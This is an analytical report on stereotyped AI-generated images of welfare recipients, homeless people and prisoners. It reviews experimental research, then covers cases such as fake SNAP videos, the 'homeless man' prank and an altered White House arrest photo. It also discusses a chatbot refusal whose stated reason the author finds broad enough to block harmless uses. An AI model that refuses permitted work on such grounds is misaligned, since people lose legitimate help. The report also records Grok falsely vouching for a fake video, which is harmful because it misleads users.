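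These results are closer than they look. The two messages differed by only 6 points in the first experiment (20 and 26 percent) and by 44 points in the second (8 and 52 percent). If participants had fully believed the messages, both experiments would imply a gap of about four points in donations between the groups. The comparison is rough because the outcomes were different, but a far more extreme message doesn't seem to have had a far larger effect.

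Thinking about race also made white participants less likely to donate to a pro-welfare organisation. The share who gave was 4.9 percentage points lower when they had to estimate the racial make-up of welfare recipients before deciding whether to donate, rather than afterwards. This may be why accurate information made no significant difference. White participants guessed that 38 percent of recipients were Black, when the true figure was about 21 percent, so a correction should have raised their support. Akesson and colleagues suggest that the correction also drew attention to race, which lowered support again.

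If pictures affect viewers the way percentages do, a picture of a Black welfare recipient could lower white viewers' support for welfare even in a demographically accurate set of images. But reading a percentage is different from glancing at an illustration, and the team did not test pictures.

### Mug shots and a petition

Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration*, tested white voters' responses to mug shots. In spring 2012, a researcher at a train station in the San Francisco Bay Area showed 62 white registered voters a 40-second video of 80 mug shots. In one version, 25 percent of the inmates were Black, about the same as in California's prison population. In the other, 45 percent were Black, about the same as among prisoners sentenced under the state's three-strikes law, which could impose a life sentence for a minor third offence.

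The voters could then sign a real petition to soften the law. Of the 29 people who saw the version with fewer Black inmates, 15 (52 percent) signed, compared with 9 of the 33 (27 percent) who saw the version with more. Both groups considered the law too harsh, and to about the same degree.

A difference of 24 points is large, but the sample was so small that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 48 points. If one more person in the second group had signed, the result would no longer have been statistically significant. The researchers had decided to collect data until the petition had enough signatures statewide, so their own results did not determine when they stopped.

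Voters who had just seen the version of the video in which 25 percent of the inmates were Black estimated that 53 percent of the state's prisoners were Black, and those who had seen 45 percent estimated 61 percent. A 20-point difference in the photographs changed the estimates by only about 8 points, so most of what the voters believed about prisoners evidently came from other sources.

In the second experiment, white New Yorkers read that their state's prisoners were either 40 or 60 percent Black, then said whether they would have signed a petition against stop-and-frisk, a police programme of street searches. A third of the 40 percent group said yes, compared with 12 percent of the 60 percent group. The 60 percent group was also slightly more worried about crime, scoring 3.98 on a six-point scale against 3.52. Hetey and Eberhardt conclude that fear of crime explains part of the effect.

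Every percentage used in these experiments was close to that of an actual group of inmates. If the effect is real, accurate pictures can also cause it, so a generator that matched official prison statistics might still produce it.

### Later tests disagree

*Structurally unjust*, a paper by psychologists at three US universities, reports three further experiments with white Americans. The table compares them with the original two. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

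| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect of the higher Black share, or of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hetey and Eberhardt, first | 62 | Mug shots, 25% or 45% Black | Fewer signed for milder sentencing (p = 0.049) |
| Hetey and Eberhardt, second | 164 | Statistics, 40% or 60% Black | Fewer would sign against stop-and-frisk (p = 0.001) |
| *Structurally unjust*, first | 241 | Chart, 40% or 60% Black | No significant effect on support for three-strikes laws (p = 0.74) |
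| *Structurally unjust*, second | 245 | Chart with 40% Black, or no racial figures | More support for three-strikes laws (p = 0.04) |
| *Structurally unjust*, third | 873 | Chart with 40% Black, or no racial figures | Less support for punitive measures (p = 0.008) |

The largest experiment's result was in the opposite direction from the original's. The explanation based on fear is also hard to defend, because the racial figures had no significant effect on worry about crime in any of the three later experiments. The one result that agrees with Hetey and Eberhardt is only just significant, and the researchers got it by excluding 42 people who misremembered whether they had seen racial figures. Excluding people for something that happened after random assignment can make the two groups less comparable.

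One change in the third experiment may explain its reversal. The caption on its chart gave Black people's share of the US population (13.3 percent) and of prisoners (40.3 percent). Next to the first figure, the second may look more like evidence of unfair treatment than evidence about who commits crimes. The researchers did not test this explanation by showing the same chart with and without the population figure. If the explanation is right, a picture's effect could depend heavily on its caption, and generated faces usually have no caption.

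A related finding about the death penalty has also failed to replicate. An influential study by Peffley and Hurwitz found that white Americans became more supportive of executions when they learned that executions disproportionately affect Black people. Butler, Nyhan and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting white backlash*, repeated the experiment with nearly three times as many participants and found no such effect. They added information about a specific Black or white defendant to try to produce a stronger effect, but it made no difference. A nationally representative survey also showed no backlash. Butler and colleagues don't settle whether attitudes had changed since the original study or the effect had never been as robust as people thought.

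The later tests described here used charts and text, so they are not failed replications of the mug-shot experiment. Faces could have a stronger effect than percentages. But the evidence that seeing more Black prisoners makes white Americans more punitive now consists of that experiment, conducted with 62 people at a train station, and related experiments with mixed results.

### Crime news and other media

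People see television news repeatedly, as they do a feed of generated images. *Priming Crime and Activating Blackness* (Dixon and Azocar, 2007) reports two experiments on whether news stories with mostly Black suspects affect viewers' support for the death penalty and their judgements of a suspect's guilt. Ding and colleagues cite research of this kind as evidence that prejudiced portrayals influence such judgements.

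Much of the effect depended on the viewer. According to the University of Illinois, crime stories led heavy viewers of crime news to connect Black people with crime, even when the stories left out the suspect's race. Those viewers seem to have assumed the suspect was Black. An article about parole with no picture might therefore bring the same stereotype to mind as one with a generated Black face, at least for someone who already holds it.

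Reviews of the wider research differ on how large such effects are. *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* combines 79 results from 21,857 people and finds a correlation of 0.31 between negative portrayals of a group and prejudice against it, which means the two share about a tenth of their variation. Positive portrayals were associated with less prejudice, with a correlation of −0.23.

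*Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities* (2026) covers 1,587 results from 155 articles and about 350,000 respondents. It reports only a weak relationship between how the media portray minorities and what majority groups think of them, with larger effects for negative portrayals than for positive ones. It finds no significant relationship between attitudes and the amount of media people consume.

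Part of the disagreement may come from the mix of methods, since the earlier review found stronger effects in experiments than in surveys. An experimenter can show people a concentrated dose of one portrayal and question them immediately. Surveys measure exposure in ordinary life, where people see that portrayal mixed with everything else, and often rely on their memory of it. Ordinary exposure to generated images is closer to what surveys measure.

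Hostile portrayals of prisoners could increase prejudice despite the null result for total viewing time. Someone who watches four hours of television a day may see few prisoners or many, and the portrayals may be hostile or kind.

### When the viewers belong to the group

Stereotypes may harm the people depicted if a landlord or benefits official absorbs them and treats those people worse. Seeing the stereotype may also harm them directly. The food-stamp experiment is relevant to the first kind of harm. Most research on the second concerns stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse or lose interest in a field when something reminds them of a negative belief about their group.

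Appel and Weber (2017), in *Do mass mediated stereotypes harm members of negatively stereotyped groups?*, combined 33 experiments with 1,831 members of stereotyped groups. In a typical one, women watched either commercials with stereotyped female characters or neutral commercials, and then took a maths test. To compare experiments that used different tests, the researchers calculated

d = (average after stereotyped media − average after other media) / standard deviation

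The average d was −0.38, a small to medium effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who had seen the stereotyped material would score at about the 35th percentile of the other group. The effect was larger for interest in a field or career (−0.53) than for test performance (−0.26).

This average may overstate the effect. Small experiments that found no effect, or the opposite effect, were rarer than expected, which suggests that some were never published. After correction for this, the plausible range for d was −0.36 to −0.19. *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* (Dolan, 2019) reports that a larger review of stereotype threat in general found effects that "range from negligible to small".

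The groups in the 33 experiments also differ from those in the generated images. Twenty-two of the experiments were about women, and five were about older people. There was virtually no effect in the only experiment with African Americans, who watched film clips before an intelligence test (d = 0.01, 90 people), or in the only one with Latino Americans (d = −0.02, 204 people). Two experiments are too few to establish that racial stereotypes in the media don't harm test performance, but these two provide no evidence that they do.

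None of the experiments concerned people with criminal records, homeless people or welfare recipients, perhaps partly because of the rules for including studies. Appel and Weber left out experiments on stereotypes of cannabis users and Christians because these groups are not defined by more fixed traits such as gender, age or ethnicity. The same rule would probably have excluded a study of people who had been in prison.

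Test scores may also be the wrong measure. A woman living in a shelter might object that pictures of homelessness almost never include anyone like her. A man with an old conviction might resent a generated felon's scowl but not mind the skin tone. Another might be relieved that the picture looks nothing like him, since nobody would then guess that he has a record. Researchers could find out by showing people such pictures and asking them, as Ghosh and colleagues did in their interviews about representation, but no published study seems to have done this with the groups covered here.

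Some of the people at risk don't belong to the group named in the prompt. If pictures of felons strengthen the belief that felons are Black men, Black men with no record may face more suspicion, while white women with felony convictions may face less. A study that recruited only people with convictions would miss the effect on Black men with no record.

### Experiments with generated faces

AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether generated faces change what people believe. In each of four preregistered studies, US participants looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each, and then estimated a percentage, such as the share of US accountants, maths scientists or tailors who are men. For that question, some participants had seen six men in the job, and others had seen three men and three women. A separate group of 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

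Seeing the pictures shifted participants' estimates in seven of eight comparisons with the group that saw none. People who had seen only men gave higher estimates of the share of men, and people who had seen a balanced set gave lower ones. Estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women wear head coverings shifted in the same way. In the eighth comparison, seeing only white chefs, dietitians or journalists did not significantly raise estimates of how many people in those jobs are white, perhaps because participants already assumed that most were.

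AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but that is true only if the original estimates were too high. In the balanced set for chefs, dietitians and journalists, only one of the six people was white, so a viewer who took the set as a guide to the US workforce could end up with a less accurate estimate. The experiment does show that people treat a few generated pictures as information about a population.

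The task may partly explain this. Before giving an estimate, participants had to state the perceived race or gender of each face, or describe features such as beards, which drew their attention to the features that varied. Someone scrolling past an illustrated article has no such prompt. Participants also gave their estimates immediately after this task, so the study can't show whether the pictures still had an effect the next day.

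Labeling the pictures as the work of an AI system or an artist made no significant difference to participants' estimates. With about 135 people in each group, though, a study like this can reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. The comparison also omits photographs of real people, the most relevant alternative. Readers may discount AI pictures and artists' pictures equally but still believe a mug shot.

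Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, studied how people judge the pictures themselves. They told some of their 495 participants that AI had made a set of pictures and told others that humans had. When the pictures showed college students, people considered them less biased if they thought AI had made them. When the pictures showed older people, participants no longer considered the supposed AI pictures less biased, and they reported more moral outrage at them than at the supposed human ones.

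Viewers may therefore accept a generator's pictures of some groups as fair but not its pictures of others. It is hard to predict how they would judge its pictures of felons. People who see a scowling, dark-skinned inmate might be outraged at the machine, or they might take the picture as a neutral summary of the facts. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, composites of such faces lowered trust in AI, but those viewers knew that the composites were meant to show how an AI depicts people.

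### How far the older research carries over

A generated portrait can pass for a photograph, so any effect that news pictures have on readers should also apply when readers mistake a generated inmate for a real one. AlDahoul and colleagues found that people can learn from generated faces even when they know the faces are not real.

Hetey and Eberhardt's results may not apply to generated illustrations. They presented their mug shots as information about the state prison system, which an illustration in an article about parole is not. Their voters also saw 80 faces in a row, while most readers of an article see one generated face, which can't convey a proportion. The food-stamp experiment showed a single recipient's face, so it is the better guide in that respect.

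The largest gap in this research is evidence on long-term effects. The experiments on petitions, donations and generated faces all measured outcomes in the same session as the exposure. Repeated exposure could build up a belief that one session barely changes, or people could get used to the pictures and stop noticing them. The earlier of the two media reviews found that longer exposure made no significant difference to prejudice, but it compared existing studies by the length of their material, which is a poor substitute for following people over months.

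A proper test would show people generated or real faces of felons and homeless people in an everyday news feed for several weeks, then ask about their views a month later. It would need to be far larger than most of the studies so far. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

participants. If the effect were a tenth of a standard deviation, that would be nearly 1,600 people per group, or about 50 times as many as in each group of the mug-shot experiment.

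A sceptic would expect such a test to find little effect. White Americans already overestimated the Black share of welfare recipients in 2021, before Stable Diffusion was released. In a pilot survey that Hetey and Eberhardt published in 2014, people guessed that 57 percent of US inmates were Black, when the true figure was nearly 40 percent. Generated images can't have caused these errors, and a picture that matches what someone already believes can do little to change their beliefs.

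Existing media may also swamp the generated pictures. Suppose that someone sees 50 pictures of prisoners a month, of which 5 are generated. If 80 percent of the generated prisoners are Black and 45 percent of the others are, the overall share rises by

0.1 × (80 − 45) = 3.5 points

In the mug-shot experiment, beliefs moved by about 0.4 points for each point of difference in the photographs. At that rate, the generated pictures would raise this person's estimate of the Black share of prisoners by about 1.4 points, too little for most surveys to detect.

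The sceptic's argument is weaker if generated pictures are common. By the same arithmetic, if half the pictures were generated, the overall share would rise by 17.5 points and the estimate by about 7. Generated pictures could also preserve a stereotype that other media were giving up. If newspapers began to choose more representative photographs, a model trained on their older ones would keep producing pictures like those, and people's beliefs might improve more slowly.

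## Documented uses of generated images of poor and accused people

Audits record a model's defaults, meaning what it draws when the prompt doesn't specify a person's traits. Outside audits, a user has chosen the subject, may have reworded the prompt several times, and has probably published only the result that suited them. A stereotype in such a picture can therefore come from the model's defaults or from what the user wanted to show.

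Picking the best of several results makes the two hard to separate. Suppose a generator gives one homeless person in five a menacing expression, and a user makes ten pictures. The chance that at least one looks menacing is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

A user who wants a menacing face can usually get one without asking for it, even from a model that seldom draws one, by generating pictures until one appears. To tell whether such a face reflects the model's default or the user's intent, an investigator would need the prompt and the discarded pictures, which people who post these images rarely publish.

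### Fake food stamp recipients during the shutdown

In autumn 2025 a US government shutdown threatened SNAP payments to about 42 million people, and fabricated videos of recipients spread on social media. The health policy organisation KFF monitored the videos and reported in *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* that most showed Black women arguing with shop staff about their benefits, stealing groceries, or boasting about living on public money without a job. Several gained millions of views within days.

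The makers are largely anonymous. AfroTech, citing the website Futurism, reported that one used OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to make a video in which a Black woman trades her food stamps, worth $2,500 a month, for cash. *Fox News Spreads Misinformation After Airing Racist AI-Generated SNAP Videos* (2025), an OECD entry in a public record of AI incidents, also names Sora.

On 31 October the Fox News website ran a story headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown", which treated AI videos of SNAP recipients as real. The story quoted a mother who said taxpayers were responsible for feeding her children and another who complained of having seven children by seven men, according to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*. Fox then rewrote the story under a headline about viral AI videos of recipients complaining,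 and an editor's note acknowledged that the first version had not mentioned that some of the videos appeared to be AI-generated.

The claim that recipients were threatening to loot shops relied on TikTok clips, so the fabrication undermined the story itself, although the note describes the error as a missing label. Anyone who read only the original headline would have seen that claim without watching any of the videos.

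The plots of these videos almost certainly came from users, since the prompt "a SNAP recipient" alone gives no reason to expect a shoplifter. A generator that also produces speech could have supplied some of the dialogue. The women's race is harder to explain. The welfare recipients in SDXL's images were neither overwhelmingly female nor especially dark-skinned, but Sora 2 is a different model, and nobody appears to have measured the gender and race of the people in its videos for such prompts.

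The stereotype is much older than either model. KFF notes that news reports linked the videos to the "welfare queen" of the 1980s, an imagined Black woman who cheats the benefits system. In HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online*, the folklorist Tom Mould says so many of the videos take place in grocery stores because shoppers there see strangers pay with benefit cards, judge what they buy, and suspect fraud if the strangers don't look poor.

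KFF responds to the videos with the finding that more than 98 percent of people receiving SNAP benefits were eligible. This rebuts the idea that many recipients don't qualify, but it doesn't show how rare it is for people to sell their benefits, as in the scene AfroTech described, because eligible recipients could do that too.

### The "homeless man" prank

Rae Spencer, a content creator in Florida, used an image generator to make a picture of a grey-haired, bearded, barefoot man on her doorstep, then texted it to her husband and asked whether he knew the man. She also sent pictures of the man on their couch and asleep in their bed. Her husband called her, shaking with fear. More than 5 million people liked the video she posted of the exchange, according to NBC News' *'AI homeless man prank' on social media prompts concern from local authorities*. By October 2025 the prank had spread across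 TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Police said most of the people playing it were teenagers.

Some people who received AI "homeless man" prank images called the police. In *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank* (Najib, 2025), a police captain in Salem, Massachusetts, describes three incidents in which people believed a break-in was under way. Police in Round Rock, Texas, answered two such calls in one weekend. The BBC's *Police issue warning over AI homeless man prank* reports a call to Dorset Police from a parent who thought a stranger was in the house with their daughter. Chinese police responded to a similar prank, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025).

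The greatest danger came from the police response. Police in Yonkers, New York, pointed out that officers were racing to these calls with lights and sirens, and could enter a family's home to seize an intruder who didn't exist. The news reports describe no injuries. In Brown County, Ohio, the sheriff's department said two juveniles faced criminal charges but did not specify the charges.

NBC News found no law aimed at this use of AI, though older laws may cover it. Fall River Reporter's *Police in Massachusetts warn that not only is viral AI TikTok prank* reproduces the state law that Salem police cited. It applies to anyone who wilfully and maliciously makes a false emergency report or causes someone else to make one. The penalty is up to two and a half years in jail or a $1,000 fine. A teenager whose prank prompts their mother to call 911 could therefore be liable, if a court accepted that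 a prank can be malicious.

This is one of the few cases for which a typical prompt is public. Police1's *‘AI homeless man prank'*, a guide from a news site for police officers, gives the wording "add a picture of a homeless man on my couch" for Google's Gemini. The prompt specifies a man, so the picture can't show whether Gemini would have drawn one anyway. It doesn't mention a beard, bare feet or messy hair, so if Spencer used a similarly short prompt, the model added those details by default. However, she may have described the man in full.

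Users came up with the idea of showing a homeless man as an intruder. Staffordshire Police warned of versions with other strangers, such as workmen, so the prank doesn't require the intruder to be homeless. Most people who played it still chose a homeless man, presumably because they expected him to be more frightening. Salem police said the prank "dehumanizes the homeless". A hoax in Oak Harbor, Washington, reached beyond one family. A social media post appeared to show a homeless person on a high school campus, and the police had to tell the public that it was false.

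NBC News also tested two chatbots by asking each for an image of a homeless man "in my home". ChatGPT refused, saying that depicting someone in a situation of homelessness could be exploitative or disrespectful, and Gemini complied. A single request to each is weak evidence of how they usually respond, since a chatbot that refuses once may comply on a second try. ChatGPT's stated reason would also rule out images that aren't meant to deceive, such as an illustration for a shelter's leaflet.

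### Charity campaigns and stock pictures

Charities have published generated pictures of poverty for very different reasons. Arsenii Alenichev, who studies the production of global health images at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has collected more than 100 that organisations and individuals used in social media campaigns against hunger or sexual violence. *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* (Down, 2025), a Guardian article, describes some of them, including children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek.

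"Poverty porn" is an older term for pictures that sensationalise suffering to win pity. Alenichev calls the AI-generated kind "poverty porn 2.0". *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025), a comment in The Lancet Global Health, sets out the ethical problem.

Three large organisations have changed course after using such images:

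- In 2023 the Dutch arm of Plan International, a children's charity, released a video against child marriage whose generated characters included a pregnant teenager, an older man and a girl with a black eye. The charity has since adopted guidance that advises against using AI to depict individual children.
- Amnesty International illustrated police violence in Colombia with generated images of a screaming girl in the grip of riot police. According to PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Amnesty had labelled the images as generated but quickly withdrew them after critics said they put its credibility at risk.
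- In 2024 the United Nations posted a video with generated "re-enactments" of sexual violence in war, including the testimony of a Burundian woman. It removed the video after the Guardian asked about it, and a spokesperson called it an improper use of AI.

Stock libraries sell similar pictures to anyone. Down found dozens on Adobe Stock and Freepik by searching for terms such as "poverty". Joaquín Abela, Freepik's chief executive, told the Guardian that the people who use the images were responsible, not the platform. Users around the world make the pictures and can earn a fee when a customer licenses one. Freepik had tried to diversify its pictures of lawyers and chief executives, but Abela said nobody could do anything if customers wanted images a certain way.

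Image libraries decide which of these pictures to accept and which to put at the top of a search, though demand can explain why people upload them. Freepik's work on lawyers shows that the company can influence what customers see. Alenichev argues that the libraries should never have published the most racialised images.

Benest (2025) notes in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* that the libraries clearly mark these pictures as AI, so buyers know what they are getting. People who later see a picture on a campaign poster may not know it is AI-generated, because the label on the library's website isn't automatically included with the image.

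#### Who put the stereotype there?

The captions that Down quotes hint at whether the user or the model determined the race of the people in some stock pictures. "Asian children swim in a river full of waste" specifies a race, and another caption specifies a white volunteer and Black children in an African village. If the captions resemble the prompts, the users asked for those racial roles. "Photorealistic kid in refugee camp" does not specify the child's race, so the model may have supplied it. This evidence is indirect, because sellers can write captions after making a picture.

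In tests by Alenichev and his colleagues, Midjourney added details that the prompts had not requested. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) reports that one image Midjourney 5.1 produced for "doctors help children in Africa" showed an elephant as the doctor. The researchers also ran "British slave trader" 100 times in Midjourney 5.2, and 96 of the pictures showed Black people as the traders, according to Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader*. For "British slave owner", the number was 81.

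Users who typed those words probably did not want a result that reverses the roles of the people who ran Britain's slave trade and the people they sold. The counts are too lopsided to be chance. A likely explanation is that Midjourney associates the word "slave" with Black people and depicts whoever is in the picture as Black, much as SDXL put the colour of one object on another. An organisation could therefore get a racial stereotype from a prompt that does not mention race.

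Sadki, who writes about the aid sector, objects that charities should not be able to blame software for their own lack of imagination. This is persuasive for finished campaigns, because a model's default may explain the first picture, but the charity's staff can discard it and decide what to publish. The objection is weaker for a small organisation that gets much the same picture however it words the request.

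#### Privacy and the reply to it

The charities' strongest defence is that an invented person can't be harmed by being recognised. Plan International said it wanted to safeguard "the privacy and dignity of real girls", and Amnesty wanted to avoid exposing real protesters. Police can use a published photograph to find a protester, and a girl who depends on a charity may not feel free to refuse its photographer. Researchers at the University of East Anglia add that generated images could spare people the trauma of posing as victims for a campaign.

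Alenichev and colleagues also note that a photographer for a global health campaign can cost thousands of dollars and need several days of preparation, whereas a generator takes minutes and requires no travel, consent forms or copyright negotiations. According to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025), which shows a generated woman and child on cracked earth, such a picture takes barely ten seconds to make in Midjourney. Cuts to aid budgets have made these savings more tempting. However, the savings benefit the charity and would exist even if no one's privacy were at stake.

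Fairpicture, a Swiss organisation that promotes ethical photography for charities, rejects the privacy defence in *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* (2023), writing that "Privacy isn't a justification". It argues that replacing people with stereotypes takes away their consent and their say in how the story is told. Benest argues that a picture of a starving child still objectifies the communities it is meant to represent, even if nobody posed for it.

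Both the defence and the reply can be right, since one is about individuals and the other is about groups. But the defence is weakened because privacy doesn't require this kind of picture. Plan International could have hidden the real girls' identities with a drawing or a photograph taken from behind, without inventing photographic evidence of a black eye. Fairpicture suggests maps, diagrams, existing photographs with renewed consent, and new work by local photographers. These suggestions are sensible, though Fairpicture has an interest in the last one.

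Real photographs don't solve the problem by themselves. A woman can consent to a picture of herself, but not on behalf of everyone viewers will associate with it. The magazine photographs that Gilens studied showed real people and still over-represented Black people among the poor. Image generators remove one remaining constraint, since a photographer has to find a real person in a real place, while a user can keep adding mud and tears to the image.

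Charities can also generate images of people with their consent. Benest praises Breast Cancer Now's "Gallery of Hope", which used AI to picture women with incurable cancer in the futures they imagined for themselves. The women had a say in what the pictures showed. A charity could do the same with people who have lived in a shelter and want to describe it without showing their faces.

Donors may not accept the trade-off. The East Anglia researchers studied public comments on charities' AI images and found that some people welcomed the images as protection for vulnerable people, while others rejected them because they wanted an "authentic witness". Discussion often moved from the cause to the technology. The comments come from people who felt strongly enough to write them, so they can't show how most donors reacted or whether those donors gave less.

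### An altered photograph of an arrest

Federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, on 22 January 2026 over a protest that had disrupted a church service in Minnesota. The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an Associated Press fact check, reports that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time. At 10:54 the White House posted a version in which she was in tears. The badge behind her and the light through the curtain were in the same positions in both pictures, so the pictures could not show different moments.

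The White House's caption called the arrested protester a "far-left agitator", and Vice President JD Vance reposted the picture, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. When asked about the picture, the White House pointed to a post in which its spokesman Kaelan Dorr wrote that "the memes will continue". The administration had often posted AI images before, but those were mostly cartoonish, while this one looked real (Fortune, 2026). NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* noted that the picture carried no watermark or other sign of editing.

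The activist's husband filmed her arrest. She never appears to cry in his video, which runs more than seven minutes, according to *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026). In the video, an agent who was also filming her promises that his footage is "not going to be on Twitter".

It is still unclear which tool made the change. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that it was probably AI. Journalists then ran the picture through SynthID, Google's system for detecting the hidden marks its AI tools leave in images. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that the first test indicated Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later one classified it as authentic, and Google could not explain the difference.

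Someone presumably requested the tears, since an editing tool would be unlikely to add them to a calm face. In IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*, Levy Armstrong said the edit had also darkened her skin and exaggerated her features, and compared it to racist propaganda of the Jim Crow era. The digital rights group EFF also described her skin as darker. Whoever made the edit may have requested that change too, or the tool may have made it without being asked.

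Both possibilities can be tested because the original photograph is public. A researcher could first measure skin lightness (L*) in the original and edited versions. If her face is darker in the edited version but the wall behind her is not, the edit changed her skin and not just the exposure. The researcher could then prompt several editing tools to make the woman in the original cry, 50 times each. If her skin regularly comes out darker, the tools' default behavior could explain the change. If it never does, somebody probably asked for darker skin, though a different tool or version might behave differently.

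Levy Armstrong, unlike the invented recipients and intruders, was a real defendant awaiting trial. Her attorney, Jordan Kushner, said the picture prejudiced potential jurors. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer The Intercept consulted, thought some people might take her apparent fear as a sign of guilt. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer it consulted, did not expect any judge to dismiss the charges or impose a meaningful penalty over the picture. Burris reports in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* that the case was still in court in November 2026, when her lawyers challenged the wording of the indictment. The picture's effect on a jury, if any, is therefore still unknown.

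### Detention camps, cleared tents and riots

Some official images mock detainees without showing them. In June 2025 Florida's attorney general proposed "Alligator Alcatraz", an immigration detention centre in a swamp. Ten days later the Department of Homeland Security posted a generated picture of alligators wearing Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) caps in front of a prison fence. Flores Ruiz describes a second image in *Swamp Slop and Fake Moats*, which X users shared the same day and which shows the centre surrounded by a moat full of alligators. By the end of July, news articles had used the moat picture too.

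The joke relies on readers imagining people being eaten as they try to escape. Neither picture shows a detainee's face, so there is no skin tone or expression to attribute to a model, and an audit that counts faces would miss this kind of demeaning image.

A third fake, a video sympathetic to the detainees, appeared to show floodwater rising among caged bunk beds and was viewed nearly 10 million times. Grok, the chatbot on X, wrongly told users that the video was authentic and credited it to Jason Delgado, a reporter who had posted real footage of water seeping into the centre. Delgado's post had about 3 percent as many views. Flores Ruiz argues that such fakes make a modest but real leak seem unimportant, and turn arguments about conditions inside into arguments about which pictures are genuine.

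PolitiFact examined AI-generated TikTok videos from August 2025 that appeared to show police clearing homeless encampments in Washington, D.C. The videos had AI watermarks, and people in them vanished partway through. However, officers really were clearing encampments in the city at the time.

A realistic generated picture can also lend support to a claim about an event that may never have happened. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, an image circulated of an elderly couple in their underwear beside masked rioters, with the claim that the rioters had robbed them and made them undress. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) found that the picture was AI-generated and the incident unconfirmed. The image shows what the rumour described, so whoever made it probably asked the generator for that scene.

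### How common are such images?

These cases show that people publish such images and that some reach very large audiences, but they can't show what share of generated pictures of poor or accused people is stereotyped. Down calls the prevalence of AI poverty imagery hard to quantify, and Benest says it is unclear how widely charities use stock versions.

Available counts of the homeless man prank measure different things. NBC News found more than 1,200 TikTok videos under the prank's hashtag. Police1 reported 19.7 million posts for a search phrase about the prank, but that number probably includes views or loosely related videos. Police counted three incidents in Salem and two in Round Rock. NewsNation's *What is the 'AI homeless man prank'?*, citing The New York Times, reports that police in at least four US states had received calls about the prank, but this figure doesn't measure the number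 of calls.

News coverage also selects for offensive images. If s is the true share of stereotyped pictures, and reporters are r times as likely to write about a stereotyped one as about any other, then

share among reported cases = s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

Reported cases alone can't show how often generated pictures of poor and accused people are stereotyped, because reporters may be more likely to cover the stereotyped ones. Suppose that 85 percent of reported cases involve a stereotype. It could be that 10 percent of all such pictures are stereotyped and reporters are about 50 times as likely to cover those as the others, or that half are stereotyped and reporters are about six times as likely to cover them. The OECD's incident record has the same problem because it draws on press reports.

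Other images are never reported because nobody recognises them as generated. Viewers could tell that many of the SNAP videos were fake because the sound and picture didn't match. As generators improve, fewer fakes will have such flaws, so the number of reported cases could fall even as the number of fakes rises.

Stock libraries would be a good place to start a proper count because they label their generated pictures. A researcher could take random samples of generated pictures and photographs from the results for "poverty", "homeless person" and "prisoner", then ask people who don't know which pictures are generated to record the apparent age, gender, skin tone and setting in each. That would show whether the generated pictures are more stereotyped than the photographs. It wouldn't show how often customers license each picture, which only the libraries know.

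## Attempts to change who is depicted

The simplest way to change who appears in a picture is to describe the person in the prompt. Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person" and still got mostly darker-skinned faces, though later models follow such wording better. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, got more varied people from DALL-E 3 by adding "diverse and representative" to their prompts. Without those words, "a successful person" produced a young white man in all 20 pictures.

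Users can't correct a pattern they haven't noticed, and someone who makes only one picture of a felon won't notice it. The other approaches change what a generator produces when the user doesn't specify any traits.

### Setting a target and rewriting the prompt

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Marzia Binta Nizam and James Davis of the University of California, Santa Cruz, leave the generator alone and change only the prompts it receives. Their system has the user declare what mix of people the pictures should show, which they call the target distribution. It works in five steps:

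1. The user chooses a goal, such as equal shares of each skin tone, the real makeup of a profession, or a custom mix.
2. If the goal depends on statistics, the language model GPT-4o supplies each racial group's share, with sources and a confidence score. In the paper's example for "doctor", it gives 55.2 percent white, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and 19.3 percent other, with a confidence of 0.82.
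3. If GPT-4o has no reliable figures, the system falls back on equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, about 16.7 percent each. The user can set a different fallback.
4. The system writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and divides the pictures among these prompts in the target proportions.
5. Software then estimates the skin type of each generated face, so that the user can compare the result with the target.

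With 50 pictures and six equal groups, each skin type gets eight or nine pictures.

The test included prompts for a crime suspect, someone with a criminal record, "someone struggling financially" and a person who lacks stable housing. Nizam and Davis ran these four prompts only in Realistic Vision v5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion that makes photorealistic pictures. They generated 50 headshots from each original prompt and 50 from the rewritten ones. The table shows the results alongside those for 30 occupations in the same model.

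| Prompts | Skin types before | Skin types after, with an equal target |
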